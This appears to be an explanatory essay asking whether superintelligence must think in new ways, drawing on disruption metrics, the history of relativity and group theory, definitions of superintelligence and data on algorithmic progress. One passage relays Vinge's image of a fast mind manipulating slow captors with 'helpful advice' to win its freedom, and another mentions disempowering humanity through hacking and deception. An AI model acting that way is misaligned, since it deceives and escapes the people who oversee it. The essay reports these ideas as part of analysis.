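The disruption index measures how far a paper replaces the work it cites. For any paper, let a be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only the references. The index is (a − b)/(a + b + c). It is 1 if all the later papers cite the paper without its references, and −1 if they all cite both. Among 41 million papers, those that cited more unusual pairs of journals tended to have lower disruption scores.

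Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which founded the theory of computation, scored 0.71 for disruption, yet its seven references were all standard works of logic and mathematics. This is a good argument against using journal pairs to find breakthroughs, but a weaker one against recombination. Turing designed his abstract machine by analysing how a person calculates with pencil and paper. Combining this analysis with mathematical logic was unusual, but the journals he cited would not show it.

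The statistical result is also less certain than its sample size suggests. *New directions in science emerge from disconnection and discord* (Lin, Evans and Wu, 2022) had found the opposite, that papers with unusual pairings were nearly twice as likely to be disruptive. Lin and Wu worked on both studies. The earlier study measured a paper's middle-ranking pair and the later one measured its most unusual tenth, which may explain part of the difference.

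The 2025 study also compared two versions of each of 2,461 papers and found that disruption fell as the references became more unusual. But papers often gain references in revision, and one paper in the sample went from 11 to 47. A longer list gives later authors more chances to cite something on it, which by itself lowers the disruption index. Li and colleagues reply that the index depends almost entirely on the most-cited reference, so the others should have little effect.

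In an earlier essay, *Can Generative AI Generate Breakthrough Ideas?* (2024), the same three researchers used their findings to question whether AI's success with combinatorial problems will lead to an "AI Einstein". The index alone can't support that doubt, because disruption measures what later authors did with an idea, while recombination concerns where the idea came from, and one discovery can involve both. Simulated annealing, a method for finding good solutions to large scheduling and design problems, is one of the ten breakthroughs that Li and colleagues analyse in detail. Its inventors borrowed from the physics of slowly cooling materials, and their paper scores high on both unusual pairings and disruption.

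### Normal and revolutionary science

Li and colleagues take much of their view from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that scientists spend most of their time on normal science, solving puzzles within a framework that they don't question. The framework determines which problems are worth working on and what a solution looks like. Some results don't fit, and if enough of these anomalies build up, scientists may abandon the framework for another, which Kuhn called a revolution.

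If Kuhn is right, we can learn little about revolutions by counting ordinary papers or patents, because revolutions are too rare to affect the totals. Someone could accept that 99% of research is recombination and still believe that the remaining 1% made the rest possible. However, Kuhn also thought that new frameworks keep much of the old vocabulary and equipment but use them differently. Not every part of a revolution has to be new, then, and the only way to find out how much was new is to look at particular cases.

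### Special relativity

By 1905 physicists had most of the parts of special relativity. The principle that the laws of mechanics are the same for everyone moving at a steady velocity went back to Galileo. James Clerk Maxwell had published the equations for electricity, magnetism and light. Hendrik Lorentz had worked out how to convert measurements between a system at rest in the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, and one moving through it. In modern notation, the conversion for time is

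t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²),

where v is the velocity of the moving system, x is the position of the event and c is the speed of light. Einstein derived this equation for himself, probably without having seen Lorentz's final version. Poincaré had even explained a simpler form of Lorentz's time as what moving clocks would show if people set them by exchanging light signals.

But Lorentz treated t′ as a mathematical aid, and Poincaré still distinguished it from true time. Einstein treated it as the time for a moving observer, as real as anyone else's. He started by assuming that all the laws of physics are the same for everyone in steady motion, and that light in empty space has the same speed however its source moves. These assumptions seem to conflict, because somebody chasing a beam of light ought to find it moving more slowly. The conflict disappears if two events can be simultaneous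 for one observer and not for another.

Suppose a lamp flashes in the middle of a moving railway carriage. For a passenger, the light reaches both ends at the same moment. For someone on the platform, the back wall is moving towards the light and the front wall away from it. Since the light has the same speed in both directions, it reaches the back first for the person on the platform, and both observers are right.

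Einstein inherited the relativity principle, the theory of light and, in published form, the central equation, but not the decision to give up a single time shared by everyone. That decision fits Boden's description of transformation because it dropped a rule that had limited what physicists could think. It also passes the naming test for a new concept. Once time depends on the observer, the shortening of moving objects and the slowing of moving clocks both follow from Einstein's two assumptions, and physicists no longer need separate assumptions about how the ether affects matter. Simonton can still call the theory a combination, but a list of its parts would not have shown which rule to drop. Rediscovering relativity is an attractive test for AI because it requires giving up that rule.

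### The group

Mathematicians use the word "group" for any collection whose members can be combined according to four rules:

- Combining two members always gives another member.
- When combining three in order, it doesn't matter which neighbouring pair comes first.
- One member leaves every other unchanged.
- Every member has another (or itself) that undoes it.

The 24 ways to rotate a cube back into its own outline form a group. So do the numbers from 1 to 6 if you multiply them and keep only the remainder after dividing by 7.

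Mathematicians worked with groups long before anyone defined them in general. In the 1770s Joseph-Louis Lagrange studied what happens to formulas when you swap the solutions of an equation. Around 1830 Évariste Galois used groups of these swaps to determine which equations you can solve using only arithmetic and roots. Carl Friedrich Gauss had meanwhile found ways of combining expressions in number theory that obey the same rules. In 1854 Arthur Cayley defined a group without saying what its members were, but other mathematicians took little notice for more than twenty years.

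Because the concept of a group is general, one proof can cover many cases. In any finite group, if you keep combining a member with itself, the number of steps needed to reach the member that changes nothing divides the size of the group. A quarter turn of a cube takes four steps, and 4 divides 24, the number of the cube's rotations. The powers of 2, taken as remainders after division by 7, run 2, 4, 1, which is three steps, and 3 divides 6, the number of nonzero remainders. For any prime number, the same result gives a theorem about remainders that Pierre de Fermat stated in 1640, two centuries before Cayley's definition.

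Cayley inherited the examples, the techniques and many of the theorems, but not the idea of studying the rules of combination apart from the things combined. He could reach that idea by comparing known cases and dropping whatever differed between them, which is a way of adapting old concepts. The result was still a new concept, because its name shortened many proofs. A discovery can be both a recombination and a new concept, since the first term describes how people reached it and the second describes what it does. Several people developed this concept over about eighty years, and none had to make the whole change alone.

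### The "secret sauce"

Simonton reports that Einstein believed "combinatorial play seems to be the essential feature in productive thought". People are not very reliable witnesses to their own thinking, though. The mathematician Daniel Litt told *Nature* that "we don't know what makes a human mathematician good at math", and could not say whether people owe their creativity to a "secret sauce" of their own. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that Litt was puzzled that AI systems were not already making big discoveries, given their superhuman knowledge of existing mathematics and strong reasoning.

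When Litt made these remarks in May 2026, the machines' lack of big discoveries could have meant that they lacked a special human faculty, or only that they were not yet good enough at choosing and testing combinations. We can't tell which from finished human discoveries, because either a special faculty or a long, well-guided search could have led to the same published result.

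## Does superintelligence, by definition, have to think in new ways?

Most definitions of superintelligence set a level of performance and leave open how a system reaches it. A superintelligence would have to outdo human researchers by a wide margin, but these definitions don't require it to work differently.

### Doing everything better than people

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use vast artificial neural networks and to learn from rewards, much as a child does. But he declined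 to guess what principles later machines would devise for their successors.

Good also thought that imagination could be less mysterious than it seems. Chess ideas that require imagination from an amateur are routine for a master, so a machine that had mastered the routine might look imaginative even to its programmer. To stop a machine from winning with memorised openings, which he called "parrot learning", he suggested shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game. This gives 1,440 essentially different starting positions without changing the general principles of chess.

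Good's definition requires some novelty because it covers "all" intellectual activities, including forming new concepts such as the mathematical group. A machine that never formed such concepts would not meet it. But the definition concerns what the machine can do, not how it does it. A machine that formed such concepts by comparing known cases, as Cayley may have done, could qualify if it did so much faster and more often than people do. A system that works by recombination would fail Good's test only if some human discoveries require a different process.

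In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explicitly required a superintelligence to be much smarter than the best human brains in fields including scientific creativity. He left open whether it would be a computer, a network of computers or living brain tissue.

Public definitions are similar. An October 2025 statement, signed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among others, describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that doing so would be safe.

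*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill Sanders and Casar announced in September 2026, sets a lower threshold. A system counts as superintelligent if its abilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it so that they did. It also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that the sponsors had not released the bill's full text when they announced it.

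A system could match people across a broad range of tasks without forming a new concept, because most human work doesn't require one. The part about disempowerment concerns an outcome, which a system might bring about by familiar means such as hacking and deception. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and under the summary's definition a court would have to decide what a system was able to do, regardless of whether its methods were new.

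### A formula for intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, meaning the system whose intelligence we want to measure. Formally, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
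- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- Σ means "add up", and Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's final score.

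Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight, so simple environments count most. Suppose one environment takes 3 bits to describe and another takes 10, which gives them weights of 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that earns half the reward in only the simple environment scores 0.0625, which is 64 times the score of an agent that earns the full reward in only the complex one. For the same reason, the chess computer Deep Blue scores lower than a crude learner that keeps a table of how much reward each action has earned and usually repeats the best one.

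Legg and Hutter place no limits on the agent's inner workings. They treat intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities an agent has, including ones that humans may lack. In theory, the highest score goes to AIXI, an agent that always uses the same method. Before each action, it considers every program that could have produced its experience so far, gives more weight to shorter ones and chooses the action with the best expected reward. No real computer could do this. But the amount of calculation between turns doesn't affect the score, so an agent with unlimited computing power needs no insight to get a top score.

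The formula doesn't specify a score at which superintelligence begins, and people disagree about its weights. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, although a more complicated rule also fits those numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for measuring intelligence.

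### Faster, more numerous or better

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge distinguished a faster mind from a better one in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that runs much faster, and thought even this would be formidable. He imagined being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than he did, and had little doubt that within a few years of his own time he could give them "helpful advice" that would happen to set him free.

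"Strong superhumanity" would involve more than faster thinking. Vinge found it hard to define, but he asked whether a dog's mind, if enormously sped up, would ever produce a human insight after "a thousand years of doggy living." The philosopher David Chalmers makes a related point in *The Singularity*, that an explosion of speed and an explosion of intelligence are logically independent, so either could happen without the other.

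The dog analogy shows that speed can't make up for a missing ability, but it doesn't show that people are missing one. A dog thinking at a million times normal speed would get through a thousand years in under nine hours and be no closer to understanding algebra. People, unlike dogs, can write down an unfinished idea, come back to it and give it a name, so a thousand extra years might well bring them new concepts. Vinge himself added that a dog's mind might do better if someone "cleverly rewired" it before speeding it up.

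*Superintelligence 5*, a post for an online reading group, summarises the three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguished in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks vastly better.

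A collective superintelligence does best on problems that it can divide into parts, solve in parallel and check separately. Eric Drexler's proposal for a large set of specialised AI services is one example. Bostrom imagines a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is as gifted as Einstein, 700,000 such people would be alive there at once.

Some members of the reading group doubted that numbers help so directly. One said that there may now be a thousand times as many composers as in the eighteenth century, but not a thousand Mozarts, and thought this was because a field has limited attention for new work. Others thought that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. A researcher who had published a simple early experiment on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, found that each later experiment had to be far more complicated.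 AI could ease a shortage of attention, because copies of a program can share what they learn directly. But if easy discoveries are running out, adding more minds of the same kind will help less and less, and better ways of thinking will matter more.

| Definition | What it requires | Could a system that only recombined known methods meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Good; 2025 public statement | Outperforming all people at all or nearly all intellectual tasks | Yes, if recombination can do everything that human thinking does |
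| Sanders and Casar | Matching people across a broad range of tasks, or being able to disempower humanity | Yes |
| Legg and Hutter | High rewards across many environments (no threshold) | Yes, with enough computing power |
| Vinge's weak superhumanity; Bostrom's speed form | Human thinking, but much faster | Yes, if recombination can do everything that human thinking does |
| Bostrom's collective form | Many minds that together far outperform any existing system | Probably, if most problems divide into parts |
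| Vinge's strong superhumanity; Bostrom's quality form | Thinking far better than people do, not just faster | Disputed |

### The gap between chimpanzees and humans

Nobody has met a mind of much higher quality than ours, so Bostrom argues from animals. Human brains probably have less raw computing power than those of elephants and whales, so power alone can't explain why only people do science. Co-operation can't fully explain it either. Ants live in large, orderly societies, while even small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have many of the abilities that set humans apart. Chimpanzees remain far behind people even after intensive training. Bostrom concludes that much of the difference comes from particular features of the human brain. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above us as we are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

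He also argues from human disabilities. People with congenital amusia can't hum or recognise a simple tune, though their other abilities are normal. Music therefore seems to need special circuits as well as general intelligence. There may be other talents, perhaps as useful as language, that no human has the circuits for.

Bostrom expects that problems only a quality superintelligence could solve would tend to have many interdependent parts and no steps that anyone could check separately. Some might need new ways of representing the problem that are too deep or complicated for people to find or use. He doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce the equal of Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*.

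This definition comes closer than the others to requiring new methods. In the earlier five-step search, checking each step cut the work from 10¹⁵ chains to 5,000 checks. In Bostrom's problems, the searcher can't check each step, so it needs either much better judgement or concepts that shorten the solution. But those concepts could still be combinations of older ones. A method may be beyond people because it is too long or intricate, even if they know every part of it.

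Bostrom also claims that each of the three forms could eventually create the other two. A fast or very large community of human-like minds could do research until it learned to build a better mind. He thinks present-day humanity could also eventually create all three, provided that we can build one of them. If he is right, a system that only recombined known methods could lead to one that thinks in ways no human can.

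The claim assumes that such a community can design a better mind. If that required an insight that only a better mind could have, the community would be stuck. But evolution, without any insight, produced human brains from much simpler ones through small random changes and natural selection. That took hundreds of millions of years, so it shows only that insight isn't strictly necessary. A community of intelligent designers might find a much faster way.

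### Are people already universal?

The physicist David Deutsch thinks the comparison with chimpanzees is a mistake. His argument starts from the universality of computation, which he describes in an essay for the Oxford Martin School. Given the right program and enough time and memory, a general-purpose computer can imitate any physical process in as much detail as you like. A person with pencil and paper can also follow any program, so human brains are universal in the same sense.

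The LessWrong post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* includes Deutsch's reply to the idea that parts of reality may be beyond us, just as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. He argues that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. He cites Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." Deutsch rejects the idea that people could never understand some things however much help they had, because he believes that the world is explicable and that people can explain anything that has an explanation.

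If Deutsch is right, there can't be another jump like the one from chimpanzees to humans. People are already "universal explainers", and an AI that could explain things would differ from them only in speed and memory. In his view, people still do more than rearrange what they know. The introduction to his *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) explains that he follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists guess their theories and use evidence only to test them. On this view, a superintelligence would need new ideas, but it could get them the same way people do.

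One problem is that universality concerns what is possible with unlimited time. A person working by hand at one step a second would take about 32 years to do what a computer running at a billion steps a second does in one second. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) similarly argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* that all computers are equivalent only if they have infinite memory and time, which no real computer has.

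Deutsch can answer that people can use fast computers too. But someone can run a program without understanding it. In the LessWrong discussion of *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, one participant said that even in kindergarten they could have learned the basic operations of logic, and so could have performed any computation, but with no idea why they were doing it or how it related to anything else.

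Human thinking is also limited by working memory, which holds only about four or five items at once. Naming a group of ideas frees some of that space, as Rule and Piantadosi argued, but some subjects may not condense this way. If each of 20 factors affects all the others, there are 190 pairs to consider. A person can write them all down but can't think about them all at once. A mind that could hold all 20 factors might see a pattern that a team of people would never piece together.

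Deutsch also treats the ability to explain as all or nothing, whereas people seem to have it in different degrees. Many people can't follow general relativity, and very few could have invented it. His argument is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence could have thoughts that people couldn't have even in principle. But it doesn't rule out thoughts that would take people longer than the age of the universe to work out, which would be out of their reach in practice.

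### Stored knowledge and fresh reasoning

"Thinking better" can mean knowing more or reasoning better. Psychologists call these crystallized and fluid intelligence. Remembering the multiplication tables depends mostly on stored knowledge, while proving a new theorem depends more on reasoning. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, had a version of both. It used a trained network to immediately pick out promising moves and a search to work out where they might lead.

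*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) similarly distinguishes recognising patterns from mentally simulating what might happen. A firefighter recognises a typical garage fire and knows what to do, but may have to imagine how a rescue harness would pull on someone trapped in an awkward spot. The paper argues that AI could do both better than people.

Its evidence about reasoning comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team that the psychologist Philip Tetlock led in a forecasting contest. The team's best forecasters had no particular expertise in most of the questions, but they outperformed professional analysts who had access to classified data. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.5, they scored 0.25 in the first year, compared with 0.37 for the project's other forecasters. One of their main techniques was to list what would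 have to happen for the answer to be yes, and then do the same for no. The method is familiar, and they gained their advantage by using it unusually well.

A system could far surpass people in one of these abilities without surpassing them in the other. An AI that reasoned no better than a good graduate student but had memorised the science of the year 2400 could treat many diseases that are incurable today by recalling the cures. In Boden's terms, its methods would be historically new to us but not psychologically new to the system, which would only be remembering them. An AI that reasoned far better than any human but knew only what scholars knew in 1500 might work out calculus in an afternoon. It would still have to do experiments to discover X-rays.

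One possible source of the well-read system's knowledge is a loop in which a system reasons its way to new results, stores them and then reasons from the larger store. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, started with only the rules of a game and became superhuman by playing against itself. Its network developed some concepts that human players didn't have. A system that begins by recombining known methods could therefore end up with new ones.

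This worked for AlphaZero because the rules of a game determine who has won. Practice is much less useful when feedback is poor. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites a comparison of professions in which weather forecasters, chess masters and mathematicians perform well, while psychiatrists, court judges and stockbrokers perform badly. A machine would face the same difficulty in fields where it can rarely find out whether it was right.

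### Can we rank minds at all?

Kelly objects to the idea of superintelligence because he thinks intelligence has no single scale. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, and a calculator excels at arithmetic, but each is poor at most other things. He sees intelligence as a mixture of many separate abilities and calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He also expects trade-offs to keep a mind that does everything from doing each thing as well as a specialist.

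Kelly doubts that any one system will be better than people at everything, yet he does expect AI to think in new ways. Birds inspired people to fly, but the aeroplanes they built had propellers and fixed wings, a combination found in no animal. He predicts that people will likewise invent kinds of thinking that exist nowhere in biology, and that some will help to solve problems that humans can't solve alone.

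His objection is a real problem for Legg and Hutter, who use debatable weights to combine many abilities into one number. It is much weaker against Good's definition. A machine that beat every person at every intellectual activity would be ahead however we weighed those activities, so we wouldn't need a common scale. The trade-offs are also less serious for a machine than for a brain, which has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. Engineers can add hardware to a machine or connect a specialist system for each job.

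Kelly also argues that intelligence is only one part of discovery. Thought alone won't show how cells age, and he claims that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. That last claim goes too far, since Einstein reached special relativity by rethinking results that other physicists already had. But a superintelligence would often have to wait for experiments, whether it used new methods or only recombined known ones.

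## Could superintelligence be built from AI techniques that already exist?

The answer depends partly on what intelligence consists of. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a series of blog posts in 2008. Hanson compared intelligence to a large stock of tools that many people improve piece by piece. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into how minds work could matter more than all the tools.

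The book of Hanson and Yudkowsky's collected posts begins with an imaginary company, UberTool, that asks investors to fund a set of tools that help to improve one another. The company plans to develop them in secret until it can outcompete everybody else. Hanson thought that neither UberTool nor an AI project could plausibly race ahead alone, because inventors depend so heavily on tools and ideas from the rest of the economy. Years later, in a post about the debate on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he wrote that an AI able to do many tasks well "probably needs thousands of good modules".

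Yudkowsky, like Bostrom after him, argued from the gap in intelligence between chimpanzees and humans, which he attributed to modest changes in brain design. An AI that could redesign itself might make many such changes, each helping it find the next.

One of Hanson's readers pointed out that the answer depends on whether a single learning algorithm underlies most skills, because any improvement to that algorithm would improve all the modules at once. Language models come close to this description. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that AI developers use a variety of methods, but mostly to harness the intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of data.

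Yudkowsky was also right about Cyc, a project to build an AI from a vast database of logically connected facts. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of both men's predictions, lists Yudkowsky's low opinion of Cyc among the predictions that are easiest to judge correct. ("Foom" is slang for a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities.) Hanson liked Cyc because he thought researchers overrated the importance of an AI's design and underrated how much it has to know. He was wrong about the project, but language models do get much of their ability from the amount of text they are trained on.

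### Many services or one general method

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) is closer to Hanson's view. Drexler describes AI as a growing collection of services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. One might translate documents and another design computer chips. Some services would develop new services, so AI research could speed up without any single system rewriting itself. Together, the services could amount to Bostrom's collective superintelligence.

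Developers now organise some work this way, for example by having a lead agent divide a programming job among other agents. But they usually train one general model and give copies of it different instructions, rather than building each specialist separately, so a new "service" is far cheaper than Drexler's picture would suggest.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton drew on seventy years of AI research to explain why he expected general methods to do best. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while. Simpler programs that relied on search and learning then overtook them, because these could make use of ever cheaper computing power.

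This is a good argument against waiting for a detailed theory of the mind, but a weaker one for the claim that nobody needs new ideas, because somebody had to invent the general methods too. Sutton also doesn't think language models are the right general method. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that they were probably a dead end, because they learn to imitate people and don't go on learning from the results of their own actions. He preferred reinforcement learning, a field he helped to found decades ago.

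### Is an essential idea missing?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that language models lack a world model, an internal simulation that predicts what will happen next and what each possible action would change. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that works on world models. His design predicts abstract features of a scene instead of words or pixels, because most details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, are unpredictable and irrelevant. The system would then plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions.

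LeCun has also argued that a system that writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time must eventually go wrong. If each token had a 1% chance of spoiling the answer beyond repair, a 1,000-token answer would have a 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about one in 23,000, of avoiding such an error. The arithmetic is correct, but 1% is far too high for current models, because they notice and correct many of their mistakes.

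Yann LeCun's record as a forecaster is mixed. In 2016 he compared intelligence to a cake, in which learning from unlabelled data was the cake and reinforcement learning only the cherry on top. Developers later built language models in roughly those proportions, though the share of reinforcement learning has since grown. In January 2022 he said that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object resting on a table moves when you push the table. By 2023 chatbots could answer such questions.

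The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the missing ingredient is explicit symbols, meaning rules, variables and stored facts that a program can manipulate exactly, as people do in algebra. He wants developers to combine these with neural networks. In March 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out, he published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. The title was wrong as a forecast for the whole field. He was more accurate in 2024, when he predicted that the year would bring several models as good as GPT-4 but no massive advance and no reliable way to stop models from making things up.

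OpenAI has since published figures that support part of what Marcus said about scaling. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the company's base models got little better at predicting text between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. But the finished models improved greatly, mainly through training done after the base model is built.

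Marcus has argued more recently that models which write and run code are already the hybrids of neural networks and symbolic methods he recommended. That is a fair point, and it also shows that adding symbolic methods requires little that is new, since programming languages are decades old and developers only had to connect them to a neural network.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argues in *Foom & Doom* (2025) that language models won't lead to superintelligence, but that a system using something like the learning algorithm of the human cortex will. People can build up new knowledge for years without a teacher, while the numbers a language model learned in training normally stay fixed as it works. The model can keep notes, but Byrnes thinks these are a poor substitute for learning. Like Yudkowsky, he suspects that the core of intelligence is fairly simple,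 so he thinks that once somebody finds the right algorithm, getting from an unimpressive system to a superintelligent one may take surprisingly little further research.

Nobody can check that last prediction yet, because nobody has built such a system. His doubts about language models are easier to test. They would look wrong if agents with fixed networks and good notes could run research programmes for years and keep getting better at them.

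### Measuring progress in algorithms

Anyone who thinks existing techniques are enough has to explain where recent gains came from. Further scaling and refinement might bring much more progress if they produced most of those gains, but the next large gain might need a new idea if every earlier one did.

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of ability than before. If one model needed 10²⁵ operations to train and a later one matches it with 2 × 10²⁴, algorithms have become five times as efficient. Because most tests become too easy within a few years, Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the results of many tests on a single scale, so that researchers can compare models that never took the same tests. The paper reports that the computing power needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a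 year.

Other reasonable choices give very different numbers. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through only the models that reached each capability level with the least compute, and finds a 16- to 60-fold improvement a year between 2023 and 2025. This measures how fast developers can match a level that someone else has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first.

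An earlier estimate put the total gain in the efficiency of AI algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues asked which inventions were responsible. They removed one improvement at a time from small modern models and measured how much efficiency fell. All the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from published research still left the total below a hundredfold.

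Most of the remaining gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary, whereas a transformer can look back directly at any earlier token. The transformer's advantage grows with computing power, so small experiments miss most of it. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the measured trends to the largest models, they could explain a gain of about 6,930-fold, most of it from the transformer. The extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, but Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also estimates a large gain in training efficiency from the transformer, 10- to 50-fold at large scale, compared with none from a later refinement called multi-query attention.

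*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* singles out one other change. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra computing power on larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the amount of training text should instead grow in proportion to model size. Their correction, known as Chinchilla scaling, was valuable, but it only improved the settings for a known method.

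So a few changes may account for most of the measured gain, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest. But the most important one, the transformer, was largely a new combination of existing parts. One of these was attention, the mechanism for looking back at earlier words, which translation systems had used since 2014. The inventors' boldest step was to drop the part that read words in order, which most researchers had assumed a language system needed.

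### Data and reinforcement learning

Better data may have mattered even more than better designs, at least for small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using different combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, with one of each from several years between 2019 and 2025. They tested the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions and found that improved data had made training 12 times as efficient, while improved recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient.

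The early collection contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later ones drew on the whole web, and their makers trained programs to pick out the most useful pages. This fits Hanson's account of progress. As Patel and Han point out, though, better model designs matter more for making it possible to use more computing power than for efficiency, because large training runs tend to break down. Careful data selection may also matter less for large models, which can absorb much more data.

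The basic technique of reinforcement learning is decades old, but applying it at scale to a language model's written reasoning was a new and very productive combination. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose base models were about equally good at predicting text. GPT-4o scored 127 on a scale of general ability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

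In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, says that algorithmic progress has contributed more than anything else to the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates have typically been too high. If outsiders have overestimated the computing power used to train recent models more than that used for older ones, they have also underestimated how fast algorithms improved. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

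### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

Kaplan was responding to Pachocki, who had published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, "chocolate", and average this value over every token in the text. A lower average means better predictions.

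*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) analyses the losses of 13 OpenAI models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Until early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. From February 2026 it fell at about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown, because each further reduction requires more computing power than the last.

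These small falls compound with each token. A fall of 0.156 raises the probability of the correct next token by about 17% on average, so the probability of a typical 100-token passage rises by a factor of about six million. A fall of 0.022 would raise it only ninefold. In a search guided by such probabilities, making the right path six million times more likely cuts the maximum search time by the same factor. The practical gain is much smaller because a programmer can usually write the same solution in many ways, and the model needs to find only one.

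We can't tell from the measurements whether OpenAI found a new idea. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation, in which OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problems, applied two years of accumulated research all at once and used a large amount of idle computing power. An OpenAI executive had described the model released around the time of the bend as the result of two years of research. The commenter doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, only that other explanations have to be more convincing.

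Part of the bend could come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries about this, and that GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, which can change the loss per token. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the bend, though OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

Outsiders could judge better if they knew how much computing power each model used, which Raschka would like to see on the same chart. Kaplan says laboratories rarely share even the loss figures. Nothing published so far shows that the recent gains required a new concept, and the known causes are mostly refinements and new combinations of existing techniques. But a laboratory that had found a new concept would have good commercial reasons to keep it secret, and its loss curve might look much the same.

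### Could AI find the missing idea?

Even if LeCun or Byrnes is right that an idea is missing, people may not have to find it themselves. AI already does some of the work of AI research, though it is unclear how much of the necessary judgement it has.

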